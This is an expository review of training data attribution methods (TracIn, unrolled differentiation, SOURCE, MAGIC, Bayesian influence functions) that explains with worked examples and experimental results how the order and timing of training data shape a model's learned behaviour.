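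The order of the training data matters even for the model with one parameter, θ, that learns from the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The loss on a number x is still (θ − x)²/2. This time θ starts at 0 and takes one gradient step on each number with a learning rate of 0.5, which moves it halfway to that number. It goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 1.25, then to 3.625. In the reverse order it goes from 0 to 3, then to 2.5, then to 1.75, so the same data produce a final value less than half as large.

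### TracIn

The simplest way to take the training run into account is TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. In its ideal form, TracIn adds up how much the query loss falls in each training step that uses a given example. An example with a positive total is helpful. The totals for all training examples add up to the total fall in query loss during training.

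This ideal version works only if the query is known before training starts, so the practical version uses saved checkpoints. A step on example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate. To first order, that lowers the query loss by η times the dot product of the two gradients, which gives

TracIn score = Σ η ∇L(z)·∇L(query), summed over the checkpoints

The formula assumes that the model trained on each example once between consecutive checkpoints. For a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the first-order estimate for each step and the real change in loss. They also found that one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did, because the gradients shrink once the loss flattens. Even so, researchers often use only the last checkpoint to save compute.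 This shortcut is the plain gradient dot product, which *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) calls GradDot.

The checkpoint version of TracIn ignores the exact order of the data. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that ideal TracIn almost always gives two identical examples different scores, because the model trained on them at different moments, while the checkpoint version gives them the same score. This helps when predicting what happens on average over many runs, but hurts when explaining one particular run. The checkpoint version can also score a text that was never in the training data, by estimating what a training step on it would have done at each checkpoint, so it could be used to judge new examples before adding them.

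TracIn's main weakness is that it doesn't account for anything that happens after the step. As an example, the query quantity could be the loss at 2, with training on 1, 2 and 6 in that order.

| Number | Fall in query loss during its own step | Change in final query loss if training skips that step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.195 |
| 2 | 0.844 | −0.539 |
| 6 | −1.039 | −1.039 |

The steps on 1 and 2 each brought the estimate closer to 2 at the time, so ideal TracIn scores both as helpful. But skipping either of them would have lowered the final loss, because the step on 6 overshoots and would have started from a lower estimate. The two columns match for 6 because no step follows it. The gradient version of TracIn gets even 6 wrong, with a score of +1.78. Before the last step, both 2 and 6 pull the estimate upwards, and a first-order approximation doesn't capture that such a large step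 goes too far.

### Unrolling the updates

Unrolled differentiation follows a change from the step where it happens to the end of training. Suppose training uses plain gradient descent and skips the update on z at step k.

1. The update would have moved the parameters by −ηₖ∇L(z). Without it, they differ from the original run by δ = ηₖ∇L(z).
2. At the next step, the gradient differs from the original one by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the loss on that step's data. The new difference is therefore δ − ηHδ, or (I − ηH)δ.
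3. Every later step multiplies the difference by a factor of the same form, with its own learning rate and Hessian. After T steps it is (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{k+1}H_{k+1}) ηₖ∇L(z).
4. The dot product with the query gradient at the end of training gives the predicted change in the query quantity.

If z shares its batch with other examples, its gradient counts only in proportion to its share of the batch. If the model trains on z several times, the contributions add up. For the number 1 in the example above, δ is 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.5. Each of the next two steps multiplies this difference by 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which leaves −0.125. This matches the actual change, since the estimate ends at 3.5 instead of 3.625. The prediction is exact here because the curvature never changes.

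With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later step multiplies the change by 0.9. About 35% of it is left after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. In a flat direction with a curvature of 0.01, the factor is 0.999 and 95% is left after fifty steps. An early example can therefore have a lasting effect in flat directions, even though later training soon overwrites its effect in steep ones. Where the loss curves downwards, the factor is above 1 and the change grows. A factor of 1.005 multiplies it by nearly 150 over a thousand steps.

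Exact unrolling needs the parameters from every training step. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest model anyone had applied it to as of 2024 had about 300,000 parameters.

### SOURCE

That paper's own method, SOURCE, avoids storing every step by dividing training into a few segments and treating each as stationary. Within a segment, it replaces the changing Hessians, gradients and learning rates with averages estimated from checkpoints. The long product then becomes a power of a single matrix, which is easy to compute from an EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian.

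Consider a direction with curvature σ and a segment of K steps with learning rate η. The segment shrinks any change from earlier training by a factor of about exp(−ηKσ). For the examples inside the segment, it multiplies the average gradient by

(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

An undamped influence function multiplies by 1/σ instead. With η = 0.1 and K = 100, it and SOURCE both give about 1 in a direction with a curvature of 1. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, the influence function gives 100 and SOURCE gives 9.5, because a hundred steps are too few for the parameters to move that far.

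A damped influence function, which uses 1/(σ + λ), gives values similar to SOURCE's if λ = 1/(ηK). In this example λ is 0.1, and the damped value in the flat direction is 9.1. Damping can therefore approximate the effect of training for a finite time, which gives a principled way to choose λ. An ordinary damped influence function is roughly SOURCE with one segment.

SOURCE can also handle training in stages by giving each stage its own segment. In the paper's experiments, it used six checkpoints and so took about six times as much compute as an influence function with the same Hessian approximation. It predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods on models with up to 120 million parameters. Its assumptions are least plausible when gradients change quickly within a segment, as they may while a model is learning a new ability. Using more segments reduces the resulting error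 but takes more compute.

### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) went back to exact differentiation and made it practical for much larger models. It starts with the gradient of the query quantity at the end of training and works backwards. At each step it reloads the batch and the optimiser's state, computes how much each example in the batch affected the query through that update, and carries the query's sensitivity back to the previous step. It stores only some of the states and recomputes the others.

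The retraining checks use the same starting parameters and data order, which removes the random variation between runs. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the data, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. Those two methods don't use the order of the data, so keeping it fixed puts them at a disadvantage.

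MAGIC computes the exact slope but still extrapolates linearly from it, and its accuracy falls when the share of training data removed rises to 20%. It also requires smooth training, where a small change in an example's weight doesn't change the slope much. Many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand were enough to restore smoothness, but MAGIC then can't measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

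A single backward pass scores every training example, but for only one query, and takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the compute needed for many queries. Because differentiation is linear, one pass can handle a weighted sum of queries, and their method estimates the separate scores from a set of well-chosen sums. They fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter model on short stories and tested how well the scores predicted the effect of removing 1% of the data on 500 queries. A separate pass for each query gave an LDS of 0.995, while their method reached 0.55 with 100 passes and 0.39 with 50. Nobody has yet made the method accurate for large numbers of queries without using a lot of compute.

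### Three kinds of error

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, analysed why unrolled scores differ from the true effect of skipping an update. They sort the error by its source:

- **Configuration error:** the formula assumes a different training procedure from the real one.
- **Algorithm error:** the formula relies on approximations, mainly a linear one.
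- **System error:** rounding and small irregularities in GPU arithmetic make even two identical runs differ slightly.

System error was small. The largest configuration error came from the optimiser, because the usual unrolled formula assumes plain gradient descent while developers train nearly all modern language models with AdamW. For each parameter, AdamW keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Leaving aside some small corrections, it updates the parameter by

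−η m / √v

and also shrinks it slightly towards zero. Skipping an example therefore changes m and v as well as the parameters, and these averages carry the change into later updates. The effect is also no longer proportional to the example's gradient, since v depends on the square.

Deng and colleagues introduced AdamW-influence, which tracks changes in the parameters and in AdamW's m and v together. It needs about three times as much memory and compute as SGD-influence, the version for plain gradient descent. They tested both methods by leaving an example out of one update, continuing the same run, and measuring the change in loss on other texts. The table gives the rank correlation between these changes and the influence scores for 50 training examples.

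| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| GPT-2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimiser improved the correlation by 74% to 102% in these rows. The reverse test supports the explanation. When Deng and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence reached 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047.

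Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. A higher learning rate moves the parameters further in each step, which makes the approximation worse, and the errors add up over the remaining steps. A high learning rate therefore does more harm when more steps remain. In another test on GPT-2, Deng and colleagues doubled the amount of training data, which also doubled the number of steps from 48 to 96. The correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.33 at the highest learning rate, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at the lowest. On small image classifiers, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in the last few batches almost perfectly at every learning rate, which helps explain why selecting data by looking only a few steps ahead can work well.

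The Llama results call for some caution. Training lasted 64 steps, which hardly changes the model at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the best score comes from the easiest case. To save memory, the experimenters also computed the scores from small random subsets of the parameters, which may explain some of the low correlations.

### Attribution while a model learns arithmetic

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on models learning a skill from scratch. They trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on a corpus of half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. They then tested the models on 200 problems that add first and then multiply, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. The training data contained no add-then-multiply problems, but it did include multiply-then-add problems and the closely related subtract-then-multiply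 problems.

The arithmetic came in four families with equal numbers of tokens:

- **Worked examples** state a problem in a fixed format and write out every intermediate result. The test uses the same format.
- **Primitive facts** are single operations on unrelated numbers, such as 88 × 2 = 176.
- **Verbal procedures** describe a whole calculation in English.
- **Code traces** write a calculation as a series of variable assignments.

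The 152M model solved all 200 problems after a third of its training, and the main 86M model reached 189. Models trained without arithmetic solved none.

MAGIC failed over the full run of the 86M model. The sensitivity it carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of even 0.4% multiplies a number by about 10⁵³. Single-precision arithmetic overflows at about 3 × 10³⁸, so 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Lee and colleagues then capped the sensitivity during the backward pass. This made all the scores finite, but the LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, neither distinguishable from chance. With only 12 retraining subsets per seed, the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The capped scores are also no longer the exact slope, so the failure may come partly from the cap.

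Tracing influence worked much better over short windows of training. Each main window started from a checkpoint of the 152M model and trained it for 100 steps on 25,600 new blocks of 512 tokens. Lee and colleagues scored every block in the window, then repeated the window 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the blocks.

| Window | Problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
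| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

In two of the 152M windows, the gradient dot product at the starting checkpoint scored 0.21 and 0.13 on the same retraining checks. It ranked arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful. That ranking looks like a sensible explanation of how a model learns arithmetic, and only retraining revealed that the individual scores were nearly uninformative.

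Even MAGIC's accuracy depended on the length of the window. In the 86M model, with 256 blocks per step, the LDS ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, but fell to 0.28 at 200 steps and −0.08 at 400. MAGIC also did badly with small batches, though Lee and colleagues could not fully separate the two effects because smaller batches meant more steps. The scores explain changes in loss, which falls before accuracy rises. The number of solved problems changed by only a few within a window, so no window captures the whole jump from failing to solving.

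### Scores from one run rarely fit another

A ranking that predicts retraining almost perfectly in one run can be useless for another. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in 86M windows that differed only in batch size, optimiser or damping. Rank correlations between the windows ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, and correlations between different seeds were no higher. The top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as two random selections would.

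This is consistent with the high LDS, because the retraining checks used the same starting point and data order as the original run. In the three-number model, changing the order alone can reverse a score. When the model trains on 1, 2 and 6 in that order, skipping 6 lowers the final loss at 2 by 1.04, so 6 is harmful. In the reverse order, skipping 6 raises the loss by 0.47, so 6 is helpful. An example's influence can also change sign within one run as the model learns.

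Explaining a particular model requires the scores from its own run, while choosing data for a new run requires the part of the scores that carries over between runs. Ilyas and Engstrom propose averaging the scores over several runs to predict the average result, but each run would need its own backward passes. If the agreement of 0.08 between the most similar seeds reflects a part common to all runs, an average over ten runs would correlate with that part at only about 0.7.

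### One family in both tails

The pattern across families was much more stable. For each window, Lee and colleagues took the 5% most helpful and the 5% most harmful blocks, and divided each family's share of these tails by its share of all blocks. They call this ratio the tail lift, and chance would give a value of 1. The pattern of tail lift across families largely held when they changed the seed, batch size or optimiser.

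They then measured how much the model depends on each family. Starting from the 152M checkpoint where the skill first appears, they deleted 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks, which was either all of one arithmetic family or a quarter of the web text. They trained on the rest for eight passes, with three seeds for each deletion.

| Deleted blocks | Lift, most helpful 5% | Lift, most harmful 5% | Problems solved after deletion |
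|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 of 200 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 of 200 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 of 200 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 of 200 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 of 200 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 of 200 |

Worked examples were the most over-represented family among both the helpful and the harmful blocks. This can happen because the tails depend on how widely a family's scores spread, not only on their average. For example, 20 of 100 blocks might be arithmetic and the other 80 web text. If ten arithmetic blocks each lower the query loss by 5 units, the other ten each raise it by 5, and no web block changes it by more than 1, then the five most helpful and five most harmful blocks are all arithmetic. Arithmetic has a lift of 5 in both tails, although its effects average to zero. Arithmetic blocks probably adjust many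 of the same parameters, with some blocks moving them in a direction that lowers the query loss at that point in training and others moving them in the opposite direction.

A high lift means that the query is sensitive to a family, so it would be a mistake to delete a family just because it dominates the harmful tail. When the worked examples were deleted, the model solved no problems. Ranking the four arithmetic families by lift gave the same order as ranking them by the damage from deleting them, though this would happen by chance one time in 24. Only deleting worked examples or primitive facts did clearly more damage than deleting random blocks.

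The zero for worked examples also overstates how much arithmetic the models learned from them. They were the only family in the test's format, and the trained models' accuracy depended heavily on format. On other problems within their training range, the models scored up to 99% in symbols or a familiar verbal form, but at most 2% in ordinary English. The model trained without worked examples may have been able to calculate but not to answer in the required form. Primitive facts are better evidence that the family itself matters, because they share neither the test's format nor its chained steps. The gain from deleting web text is hard to interpret because the deletion also raised the share of arithmetic from 50% to 57%.

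Scores for a window also leave out what earlier training contributed. Lee and colleagues pretrained one 86M model on web text and another on code, neither with any arithmetic, and then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the other solved 26. MAGIC predicted the effects of retraining within both arithmetic phases with an LDS above 0.99, but its scores cover only the arithmetic blocks, so they don't measure how much the earlier code training helped the model learn arithmetic.

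## Does an example's influence change as the model learns?

The arithmetic experiments showed that an example's influence can change sign within a single run. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that such changes follow a pattern because a network learns in stages, and an example that helps in one stage may hinder the next. For instance, learning about dogs may help a model learn that sparrows are animals, but later hinder it in learning how birds differ from mammals. To find such changes, they measure influence at many checkpoints instead of only at the end of training.

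### Why a network might learn in stages

The argument starts from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed. It describes an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every possible parameter setting instead of choosing one. This distribution, called the posterior, gives more probability to settings that fit the data well. If one setting is best and the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, the posterior narrows smoothly around that setting as more data arrive.

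Neural networks have no single best setting, because many settings give the same outputs. Some regions of parameter space contain a lot of settings that fit about equally well, and the theory treats these regions as simple. The learner puts most of its probability on the region with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples so far, L is the lowest average loss in the region, and λ measures the region's complexity. The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple region with a higher loss can win early and lose later.

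Suppose that region V has a loss 0.01 lower than region U, but its λ is 5 higher. After 1,000 examples, V's advantage from better fit is 10 and its penalty for extra complexity is about 35, so U is more probable. After 10,000 examples, the advantage is 100 and the penalty is about 46, so V is more probable. The two regions are equally probable at about 4,200 examples, and V's probability rises from 10% to 90% within roughly 500 examples. In the theory, such regions are called phases and a switch between them is a phase transition.

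### Bayesian influence functions

Because the theory is about a distribution over models, Lee, Smith and colleagues needed an influence score for a distribution. They used the Bayesian influence function, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, adapted to neural networks. The posterior gives parameters w a probability proportional to

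exp(−Σ ℓᵢ(w)) × prior(w)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Giving example i slightly more weight makes settings where its loss is high less probable. The average of a query quantity Q over the posterior then changes at the rate

−Cov(ℓᵢ, Q)

and this is the Bayesian influence function. If Q is a loss, the example is helpful when its loss and the query loss tend to rise and fall together across versions of the model.

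For the one-parameter model that estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 6, the posterior with a flat prior is a bell curve with mean 3 and variance 1/3. The covariance between the losses on 6 and 2 is −0.94, so the Bayesian influence is +0.94, which means 6 is harmful for a query at 2. The ordinary influence function gives +1 on the same scale. The values differ slightly because the ordinary formula uses only the slopes of the two losses at the best estimate, while the covariance also includes their curvature.

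The posterior is wide in directions where the training loss is flat and narrow where it curves sharply. Its spread therefore accounts for curvature as the inverse Hessian would, so this calculation needs no Hessian.

Sampling the whole posterior of a neural network is infeasible, so Kreer and colleagues sample only the neighbourhood of one checkpoint:

1. Start from the checkpoint's parameters.
2. Take a small gradient step on a random batch of training data, pull the parameters slightly back towards the checkpoint, and add random noise.
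3. Record the loss on every training example and query of interest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds or thousands of times, usually in several independent chains, and compute the covariances.

The pull towards the checkpoint acts as damping. When the loss is roughly bowl-shaped, the largest term in the result equals the damped influence function. Unlike the classical derivation, the definition doesn't require the checkpoint to be at a minimum, so it can be used in the middle of training. It also gives the influence between individual tokens with little extra computation, because the program already computes each token's loss.

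The method's drawback is its lower accuracy on language models. On an image classifier with 2 million parameters, it predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues also tested it on a fine-tuned Pythia-14M, the smallest of a family of open language models with public checkpoints. Its best LDS there, after a wide search over sampler settings, was only 0.11, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for the gradient dot product. They attribute this to the sampler, because nobody yet knows how to choose its settings for language models.

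In a speed test with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models tested. The advantage shrinks with more queries because EK-FAC has to approximate the Hessian only once. For now, the method is better suited to tracking averages over many tokens and checkpoints than to ranking individual training passages.

### Why influence should peak and change sign

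During a phase transition, the posterior is split between two phases. Let p be the probability of the first. The law of total covariance divides the covariance between the losses on examples i and j into two parts:

Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = average covariance within the phases + p(1 − p) × gapᵢ × gapⱼ

Here gapᵢ is the difference in average loss on example i between the two phases. The second part is there because both losses change when the model changes phase.

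If the gaps are 2 and 1 and the phases are equally likely, this between-phase term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.18. The next table assumes a covariance of −0.3 within each phase. A positive total means the example is helpful.

| Probabilities of the two phases | Between-phase term | Total covariance | Example is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 0.02 | −0.28 | harmful |
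| 90% and 10% | 0.18 | −0.12 | harmful |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | +0.20 | helpful |
| 10% and 90% | 0.18 | −0.12 | harmful |

Lee, Smith and colleagues predict from this that influence should often peak in the middle of a transition and can change sign. In the table the sign change is temporary, but it lasts if the covariance within the new phase has a different sign from that in the old one. The peak can also be harmful when the new phase fits one example better and the other worse, which makes the between-phase term negative. Peaks should be largest for the examples whose losses differ most between the phases, so the peaks could help identify what the model is learning at that point.

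But the argument applies to the whole posterior. A sampler that stays close to one checkpoint may never enter the other phase, and would then miss the between-phase term.

### Learning animals, then mammals and birds

Lee, Smith and colleagues tested the predictions on a two-layer linear network with 50 hidden units, whose learning stages researchers already understood. The network learns 15 features of eight living things. It first learns to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species such as dogs and cats.

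The influence of the dog example on sparrow changed sign, as predicted. Extra weight on dog helped with sparrow while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, because dogs and sparrows share the features of animals. It became harmful once the network started to separate mammals from birds, and was most harmful when the network's internal representations of the two groups split apart.

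The experimenters checked this by retraining the network without dog and comparing the losses at every point in training. The retrained losses, the Bayesian scores and an exact derivation for this network all changed in a similar way. The match is partly due to tuning, because the published comparison uses the sampler settings that agreed best with retraining. But damped classical influence functions showed the same trend, so the changes in influence don't depend on the Bayesian method.

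They also removed dog for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points across the 10,000 epochs of training. Removing it around epoch 3,000 worsened the network's predictions for cat the most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 improved them the most. These are roughly the times when dog was most helpful and most harmful according to the Bayesian score. The critical period for sparrow came earlier, because the network separates mammals from birds before it separates dogs from cats. They measured the losses only during each removal, so the test doesn't show whether the removals changed the finished network.

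### Brackets and repeated patterns in Pythia

The language model experiments used Pythia-14M. Lee, Smith and colleagues sorted tokens into classes by their role in the text, including left delimiters (such as opening brackets), right delimiters, word endings, and induction tokens. An induction token completes a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the text. At a series of checkpoints, they computed the average influence between every pair of classes. They used correlations instead of covariances so that tokens with highly variable losses would not dominate.

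Very early in training, left and right delimiters helped each other, but they soon became increasingly harmful to each other as the model learned to tell them apart. This resembles the pattern for dog and sparrow, where learning about one helps with the other only until the model has to distinguish them. The results were less consistent when broken down by bracket type. Later in training, opening and closing brackets of the same type came to help each other for curly, square and angle brackets, but not for parentheses.

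Induction tokens became more helpful for each other from about step 128. The effect grew until about step 30,000 and then declined, which matches earlier research on when Pythia models develop and partly lose the ability to continue repeated patterns. The experimenters also trained their own copy of Pythia-14M, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. They measured influence on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeats the first, so the model can use only the repetition for prediction. The influence between repeated tokens in different sequences rose sharply as induction heads formed. A direct measure of how strongly the attention heads continue repeated patterns began to rise slightly earlier, so the influence score indicates the transition but doesn't give advance warning of it.

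The method has a low LDS on this model, so the averages are more trustworthy than any individual score. The experimenters tested the result for induction tokens, but they did not retrain the model to check whether delimiters help and then harm each other.

### Upweighting induction patterns at different times

For that test, Lee, Smith and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps on text from the Pile, a large public corpus. In separate runs, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during one 500-step window. All runs had the same starting parameters and data order.

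| Steps with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| None | form around step 7,000 |
| 0–500 or 1,000–1,500 | form late or never become stable |
| 2,000–2,500 | form at about the usual time, but last longer |
| 3,000–3,500, 4,000–4,500 or 5,000–5,500 | form sooner, in some cases by step 5,000 |

The Bayesian influence in the run without extra weight matched this pattern. Influence between induction tokens changed slowly for the first 2,000 steps, then quickly became more helpful. Extra weight sped up learning in the windows where influence was changing quickly, and delayed or disrupted it in the earliest windows. The training text that most affects induction heads is spread evenly over training, so the difference seems to come from the model's state rather than from when that text appears.

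This is the most direct evidence that the timing of data matters for an ability. It is relevant to data augmentation because adding copies of an example also increases its weight. It also shows that more of the right data can hurt if it comes too early. But all the runs share one random seed, and a small change early in training might have different effects with another seed. No window came after induction heads had formed, so the experiment can't show whether extra weight stops helping after that point.

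### What a cumulative score leaves out

Lee, Smith and colleagues object that opposite effects can cancel out in cumulative scores such as those of TracIn and SOURCE. In the toy network, dog first helps with cat and later harms it, so its total could be close to zero even though it strongly affects cat at both times. They accept that the total may still accurately estimate the overall effect. It is the right score for deciding whether to include an example throughout training, but it can't help a developer decide when to use the example.

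They also acknowledge a gap in the theory. Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner that receives more and more data, while gradient descent repeatedly updates a single set of parameters. Nobody has shown that the two must go through the same stages. The exact derivation for the toy network relies on the known course of gradient descent, not on the Bayesian theory. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that influence changes during training than that phase transitions in a posterior cause the change.

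### Which part of training has the most lasting effect

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) separates the effects of different updates by estimating how the finished model would differ if training had skipped an example in one particular update. The method starts from the same unrolled formula as other trajectory-based methods and computes everything except the query gradient in advance. Each use of an example gets its own vector, and scoring it against a new query takes a single dot product.

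The derivation shows that an early example's effect fades mainly when later examples resemble it. A later example with the same gradient g multiplies the remaining effect by 1 − η‖g‖², where η is the learning rate, while one with a perpendicular gradient leaves it unchanged. An early text about quantum computing therefore keeps its influence if the topic rarely comes up again, and loses it if the model later trains on many similar texts. It loses influence because the later texts would have taught the model the same things anyway, not because the model has forgotten it.

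Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for three epochs and used an exact copy of one training passage, about a military video game, as the query. After the first epoch, the most influential passage was a different one, about the history of a war. The identical passage ranked first after the second and third epochs.

They then trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on 1% of the Pile and calculated the average influence of each batch on the final validation loss, adjusted for the learning rate. Influence was very high briefly at the start, stayed low for a long time, and then rose gradually until the end. The gradients are large at first and soon shrink, so later updates don't fully overwrite the effect of the first batches. Batches from the middle of training have less influence because their gradients are smaller and many similar examples follow them.

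To test whether this matters in practice, they trained the model with a method that picks batches whose gradients resemble the gradient of validation data. Using the method only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000, together less than half of training, worked almost as well as using it throughout. Using it only in the opening period, less than 4% of training, gave about half of the improvement.

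This result is more useful than the scores alone because it measures the effect of changing which data is selected. The scores have been tested less. They correlated strongly with the effects of actually removing training examples on a small digit classifier, where influence functions did badly, but they were not checked this way on the language model. They also treat the optimiser as plain gradient descent, an assumption that roughly halved the correlation with true effects in Deng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2.

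### Measuring progress towards the final parameters

All of these measures depend on the query. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, avoid choosing one by asking whether an update brings the parameters closer to where they end up. If an update moves the parameters θ by Δ, and the final parameters are θ*, the squared distance to the end falls by

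2Δ·(θ* − θ) − ‖Δ‖²

If a model's only parameter is at 1 on its way to 3, a step to 1.5 reduces the remaining squared distance from 4 to 2.25, so it scores 1.75. A step to 6 overshoots and increases the squared distance to 9, so it scores −5. Nishida and colleagues estimate each example's share of this progress from the public checkpoints of 18 Pythia training runs. The models have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and each run has 154 checkpoints.

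In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, average progress per example peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Until about step 70,000, only 0–1% of examples moved the model away from its final parameters, but 8–10% did near the end. Some increase is expected because the remaining distance is short by then and random variation probably makes up more of it.

The kinds of text that contributed most and least also changed during training. Nishida and colleagues took equal samples from 26 subject areas and looked at the top and bottom 5% of examples by contribution. In the first half of training, science and computing texts made up a large share of the lowest contributors. Later, they became more common among the highest contributors, while books and literature became more common among the lowest. This shift was broadly similar across model sizes and random seeds.

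Their results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that data from the middle of training have the least influence, but the two measures differ. An update in the middle can score highly on progress because it moves the model a long way towards its final parameters. Skipping that update would still make little difference to the finished model if later data would have moved the model there anyway.

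The approximation from checkpoints is more accurate late in training than early. On the 70-million-parameter model, its correlation with exact values was 0.62 for an early interval, 0.81 for a middle one and 0.95 for a late one. Measuring progress towards step 140,000 instead of the final step barely changed the ranking of examples, but using a much earlier endpoint changed it a lot.

More importantly, a model can be close to the final parameters without behaving like the final model, and Nishida and colleagues did not retrain any models with a different order of subjects. When they instead used a TracIn-style score for the loss on particular subjects, the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently. Many developers already add more mathematics and code late in pretraining. The study is consistent with that practice but does not show that it works better.

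### Ordering the data by influence

If influence changes predictably, a developer could try to show the model each example when it is most useful. Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, tested a version of this idea. They trained a model on randomly ordered data and saved a checkpoint after each of ten epochs. At each checkpoint, they scored every document by the cosine similarity between its gradient and those of the rest of the training data, so typical documents scored higher than unusual ones. They then trained new models on the same data, using each epoch's scores to reorder the documents for that epoch.

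Schoenegger and colleagues compared 14 training schedules, including random order and three based on ordinary measures of difficulty. They ran each schedule on three datasets of about 10 million words with two kinds of model, a 126-million-parameter RoBERTa (which learns by filling in missing words) and a 97-million-parameter Llama, training 84 models in total. Compared with random order, the best influence-based schedule raised average benchmark accuracy by 12.42 percentage points for RoBERTa and 4.62 for Llama.

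These gains are large, but they are weak evidence that timing was the cause. Sorting from high to low influence was not consistently better or worse than sorting from low to high, and reversing the order should usually make a difference if each example had a best time in training. The largest RoBERTa gain came from a schedule that dropped the less influential half of the documents in each epoch and shuffled the rest instead of sorting them. On the same dataset, a handmade schedule that went from child-directed speech to written English gained 11.77 points without influence scores.

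Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that sorting helps because, in either direction, it puts documents with similar scores into the same batch. Continuing to see the whole dataset also seems to matter. Two schedules that sorted documents by total influence and moved through them only once over the entire run lowered Llama's accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because there was only one model per combination of schedule, dataset and architecture.

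## What training text do language models draw on for facts and reasoning?

Suppose a model correctly calculates the slope of the line through (2, 3) and (5, 9). It may have trained on a page that states this exact answer, or on text that shares words with the question, such as "slope" and "line". It may also have learned the method from pages that calculate the slopes of other lines. Only the method helps the model answer questions about points that no training text mentions.

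Attribution can help tell these explanations apart because each implies that different texts should rank highest. However, the scores are approximate and usually cover only a sample of the data, and people easily find connections between a text and an answer. A pattern that people see in the top texts is therefore only a hypothesis. To test it, researchers have to remove or change that kind of text and train the model again, which they have mostly done with fine-tuning data rather than pretraining data.

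### Searching a pretraining corpus

Grosse and colleagues computed EK-FAC scores for four models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Comparing one query with the whole pretraining corpus would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so they narrowed the search in two ways.

One method was to take the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, using a variant of BM25. This is fast, but it misses cases where a model generalises between texts with few words in common. The other method was to scan unfiltered text and compare each passage with many queries at once. Hundreds of compressed query gradients fit in memory together, so the program computes each passage's gradient only once. Most of the results came from scanning at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, only a fraction of the corpus.

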